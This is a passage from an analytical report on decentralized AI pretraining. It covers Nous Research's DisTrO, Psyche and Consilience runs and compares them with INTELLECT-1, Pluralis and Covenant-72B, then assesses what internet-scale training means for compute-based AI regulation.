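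INTELLECT-1 used nearly seven times as much computation as the 15B run but still performed much worse than good models of the time. Its MMLU score was slightly above that of LLaMA-7B, which was trained on the same number of tokens, but its HellaSwag score was about six points lower. Differences in the training text may explain much of this. Jaghouar and colleagues conceded that INTELLECT-1 lagged behind models trained on ten times as much text.

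INTELLECT-1 also did not establish whether training over the internet matches centralized training. A commenter on *INTELLECT-1 Release* pointed out that the run had no centralized baseline, and that in an earlier test by Prime Intellect, a 1.1B model trained with DiLoCo needed 20% more computation to match training in one cluster. But Prime Intellect's model is much easier to judge, because Jaghouar and colleagues published its scores, the final model, intermediate checkpoints, the training text and the code. They also reported problems during the run, including one in which four of twelve machines dropped out at once and the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint. They found that GPUs spread around the world achieved about 36% of their theoretical peak speed, compared with 43% without any communication between sites. Nous published no such figure for the 15B run.

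### A test of the method

A weak model can still be a good test of a training method, because the optimizer does the same job at every step however useful the final model is. If DisTrO hadn't worked at 15 billion parameters, perhaps because the compression lost too much or the workers' separate momentum pushed the model in different directions, the loss would probably have stalled or jumped within the first few thousand steps. Training to 20 tokens per parameter would have tripled the cost, and matching INTELLECT-1's 100 would have multiplied it by 15.

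A short run can miss problems that appear late in training. As training goes on, the loss falls more slowly and the useful signal in each gradient weakens relative to the noise, which might make it harder to pick out the few coefficients worth sending. The 1B experiments reached about 85 tokens per parameter without obvious trouble. The 15B run used a model 12 times larger but stopped at 7 tokens per parameter, so it did not test whether the method works over a long training run at that size.

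Nous seems to have seen it the same way. It called the training a "test run", and the 15B model does not appear in Nous Research's dated release list, which includes the DisTrO report and the DeMo paper. Nor does it appear in the later list on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. On 11 December 2024, about a week after the run should have ended, Nous released a new 3-billion-parameter Hermes model based on Meta's Llama 3.2.

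## What did the run lead to, and why did it matter for AI policy?

Nous Research treated the 15B run as the proof of concept for a larger, public network. In January 2025, about a month after training should have ended, it announced that Psyche, the software behind the run, would become that network, coordinated through the Solana blockchain. Nous planned to pretrain, fine-tune and serve its next models there on idle GPUs, from data-center H100s to the 4090s in gaming PCs.

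Many of the company's researchers had opposed using a blockchain until a breakthrough in decentralized training, presumably DisTrO, co-founder Karan Malhotra told SiliconANGLE (2025). He conceded that the technology left "a lot of room for grift". The blockchain did attract an investment, which *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025) reported in April, at a valuation of $1 billion based on crypto tokens.

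### What Psyche added

In the 2024 run, an ordinary server presumably coordinated the machines. Psyche instead uses a program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator. It keeps the list of participants, starts and ends each phase of training, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which text. The machines send their training results directly to each other because the results are much too large for a blockchain.

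Nous had an economic reason for letting machines join or leave between blocks of training steps, which are called epochs in Psyche. A data center will rent out idle GPUs for less if it can soon take them back for a better-paying customer.

The coordinator also picks some machines at random to act as witnesses. Each witness uses a Bloom filter to record which results it has received. The filter is a compact list that occasionally shows an item as present when it isn't. Once enough witnesses have reported, training moves on.

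Witnesses can confirm that a result arrived, but not that it was produced honestly. Each machine also publishes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its result. The hash shows only that the file has not changed since the sender hashed it. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto finance company, mistakenly describes the hash as proof that the machine did the work correctly, when even meaningless numbers have a valid hash.

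Nous wanted to check machines' honesty by giving two of them the same text and comparing their results. DisTrO widens the usual small differences between results because the coefficients each machine selects depend on its own slightly different copy of the model. Nous therefore proposed several measures of similarity, such as how far the selected positions overlap and how much the values differ in total. Setting the limits is hard because strict ones reject honest machines and loose ones let an attacker alter the model slightly at every step. Nous did not know how far such changes could add up. With this problem unsolved, the test network admitted only approved providers.

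### Consilience

Nous launched its first big run on the network in May 2025. The run was meant to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens of web text and code, about 200 times as many as the 15B model probably saw. Nous avoided datasets designed to raise test scores because it wanted a model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity".

The run reached about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan, according to a competitor's paper, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Nous does not seem to have published a final count. Hugging Face lists three folders of Consilience checkpoints, the last updated on 14 August 2025. If training lasted from mid-May until then, it averaged about 150,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the planned 20 trillion tokens would have taken more than four years.

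Training was also less smooth than Nous had reported for the 15B run. Galaxy Research described several sudden jumps in the loss, after which the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and added a safeguard that skips abnormal updates.

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the end of the run as a success. It says that Consilience had shown that training over the internet worked at this size, and that Nous was now moving "from provability to performance". It does not mention the 20 trillion tokens.

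The model's quality may have been another reason to stop. When Lidin and colleagues tested a public checkpoint, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. On all seven of their tests, it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 and Meta's much smaller LLaMA-2-7B, even though its training had used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's and about 3.4 times as much as LLaMA-2-7B's.

This is the largest public test of Nous's approach to pretraining, and the result is discouraging. But it doesn't show that DisTrO was the cause. Nous stopped training early, skipped the final stage of high-quality text that usually raises scores, and chose its data for breadth. There was again no matching centralized run to isolate the optimizer's effect.

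### Back to other companies' base models

After Consilience, Nous used Psyche for smaller experiments. Hugging Face lists six models of about 4 billion parameters whose names seem to refer to different mixtures of training text. This fits Nous's plan to find a good recipe before training its next large model.

Psyche's main product so far is Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter chat model. Nous post-trained it on the network from a base model by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The run used 24 nodes in various data centers and averaged 144,000 tokens per second. According to Nous Research, the machines exchanged all their data while computing, so training was as fast as in one place, and the Psyche version beat a centrally trained version on a set of tests. This is better evidence than anything Nous released about the 15B run, because Nous published both models and anyone can compare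 them, but it covers only post-training.

Nous has since turned to Hermes Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer, released in February 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that the company raised the money in October for a business version. A month later, in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), Nous presented a new model it had post-trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and thanked companies like Alibaba for providing "the raw materials". Two years after the 15B run, Nous still depends on base models that other companies give away, which Quesnelle had hoped DisTrO would change.

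It's unclear how active Psyche is in late 2026. Nous does not appear to have announced another large pretraining run. In a May 2026 index of the Nous Research forum, the latest thread about Psyche's plans dates from 9 October 2025. In another thread from that month, someone building a PC around a new gaming GPU was still asking how likely they were to be able to contribute.

### Larger runs by others

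The table compares the 15B run with the main pretraining runs done over the internet around the same time or later. The FLOP figures use the same rule of thumb as before.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous 15B (2024, partly inferred) | 15 billion | 100 billion | 0.9 × 10²² | Five companies |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
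| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B (under way in May 2026) | 8 billion | Up to 1.3 trillion | Up to 6 × 10²² | 92% Pluralis, 8% contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 × 10²² | Anyone with enough GPUs |

The startup Pluralis splits the model itself among the machines, so no participant needs enough memory for all of it and consumer GPUs can take part. Epoch AI counts an earlier 8-billion-parameter Pluralis model among the largest decentralized runs of its time, and mentions a 7.5-billion-parameter one that Pluralis trained with volunteers. In May 2026, the live page of a newer Pluralis run, *Agora*, showed 61 machines. For each unit of hardware capacity, they processed about 63% as many tokens as a centralized setup. Outsiders could take part, but Pluralis operated nearly all of that capacity itself.

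Covenant AI came closest to what Nous had described. It let anyone join its 72-billion-parameter run through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in cryptocurrency. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 per round. They used SparseLoCo and trained for 30 steps (about 20 minutes) between exchanges, each of which took about 70 seconds.

Covenant AI also partly addressed the problem of dishonest strangers. Its software measured whether a participant's update was useful, rather than whether the participant had done the calculation correctly. A validator applied the update to the model and checked how much the loss fell on a small sample of text. If the update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the validator gave it a negative score, since the participant had probably copied someone else's work. Only the best-scoring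 updates, at most 20 per round, went into the model. This method doesn't need matching results, but an update that lowers the loss on a few samples could still be harmful.

Lidin and colleagues reported that Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. It has a somewhat unfair advantage in this comparison, because LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant AI could use newer, better-filtered text and finished training on high-quality data. Still, a model from an open network had matched a good centralized one from less than three years earlier, which Consilience had not come close to doing.

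The hardware requirement effectively excluded hobbyists from "open" participation. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which Galaxy Research says cost $30,000 or more apiece, for a total of at least $240,000.

### Does this weaken the hold of large companies?

Training the most capable models takes enormous data centers, which only a few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this, because a government that knows where the computing power is can tell who might be training a powerful model. If thousands of scattered machines could do the same work, these proposals would be much harder to enforce.

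In Import AI in December 2024, Jack Clark cited the DeMo paper and the 15B run and wrote that with such methods, "big blobs of compute are less central to AI policy". He expected a few companies with vast computing resources to gain influence over the most advanced AI. He thought one benefit of these methods was that groups of people and organizations could now pool their machines to counterbalance those companies. But he called it "the ultimate question" whether the method would work for models with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters.

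Covenant-72B has since resolved part of that question, though it was trained with a different method. The counterbalance is less evident. Nous controlled its own run and later went back to using other companies' models, and Pluralis supplies most of its own hardware. Even Covenant AI's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

Training across distant sites may strengthen the large companies that Clark hoped it would counterbalance, because they can use it too. In the same issue, Clark predicted that access to electricity would decide future competition, and splitting a run among several sites makes it easier to find enough power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers with fiber.

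### Can governments still see who is training?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to oversee AI, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated. They argued that oversight depends on who owns the chips, not how many buildings hold them. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The sites would still be large, and connecting them would require extensive construction.

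The 15B run fits their argument well. It spanned two continents, but any of its five professional suppliers could have told a regulator who the customer was. The argument applies less well to a network of many small owners. For that case, Transformer relied on Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who thought the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Epoch AI's December 2025 review was more optimistic about the technology. It concluded that combining known compression methods would probably make frontier-scale training over the internet feasible, with some loss of quality, but it expected decentralized projects to fall short because they could not gather enough GPUs.

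The largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation they used had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half).

Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last that long. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a frontier run by 2025 standards. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralized runs could still grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, which it said would take three to six years at the current rate. But at 20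 times a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

Figures from 2026 support this. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, which had stopped the previous summer. That would narrow a 1,000-fold gap with Grok 4 to about 600-fold, but frontier developers have since moved beyond Grok 4. The network was also probably smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the gap more than 4,000-fold.

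Reinforcement learning could weaken Heim and Pilz's reassurance, although Erdil stressed how uncertain this was. In this kind of post-training, a model improves by producing many answers and learning from those that score well. The work is easier to spread out because machines can produce answers separately and need to exchange updates less often. The evidence so far is mixed. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to produce answers for INTELLECT-2, but trained its larger successor in a centralized setting.

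Decentralized runs can also matter for regulation without reaching the frontier. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 15B run used roughly a thousandth of that and Covenant-72B about a twentieth, but a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could pass the threshold in two months. Regulators would then have no large data center to inspect. They could still hold a company responsible if future runs resemble those so far, in which one company chose the model, the training text and the software.
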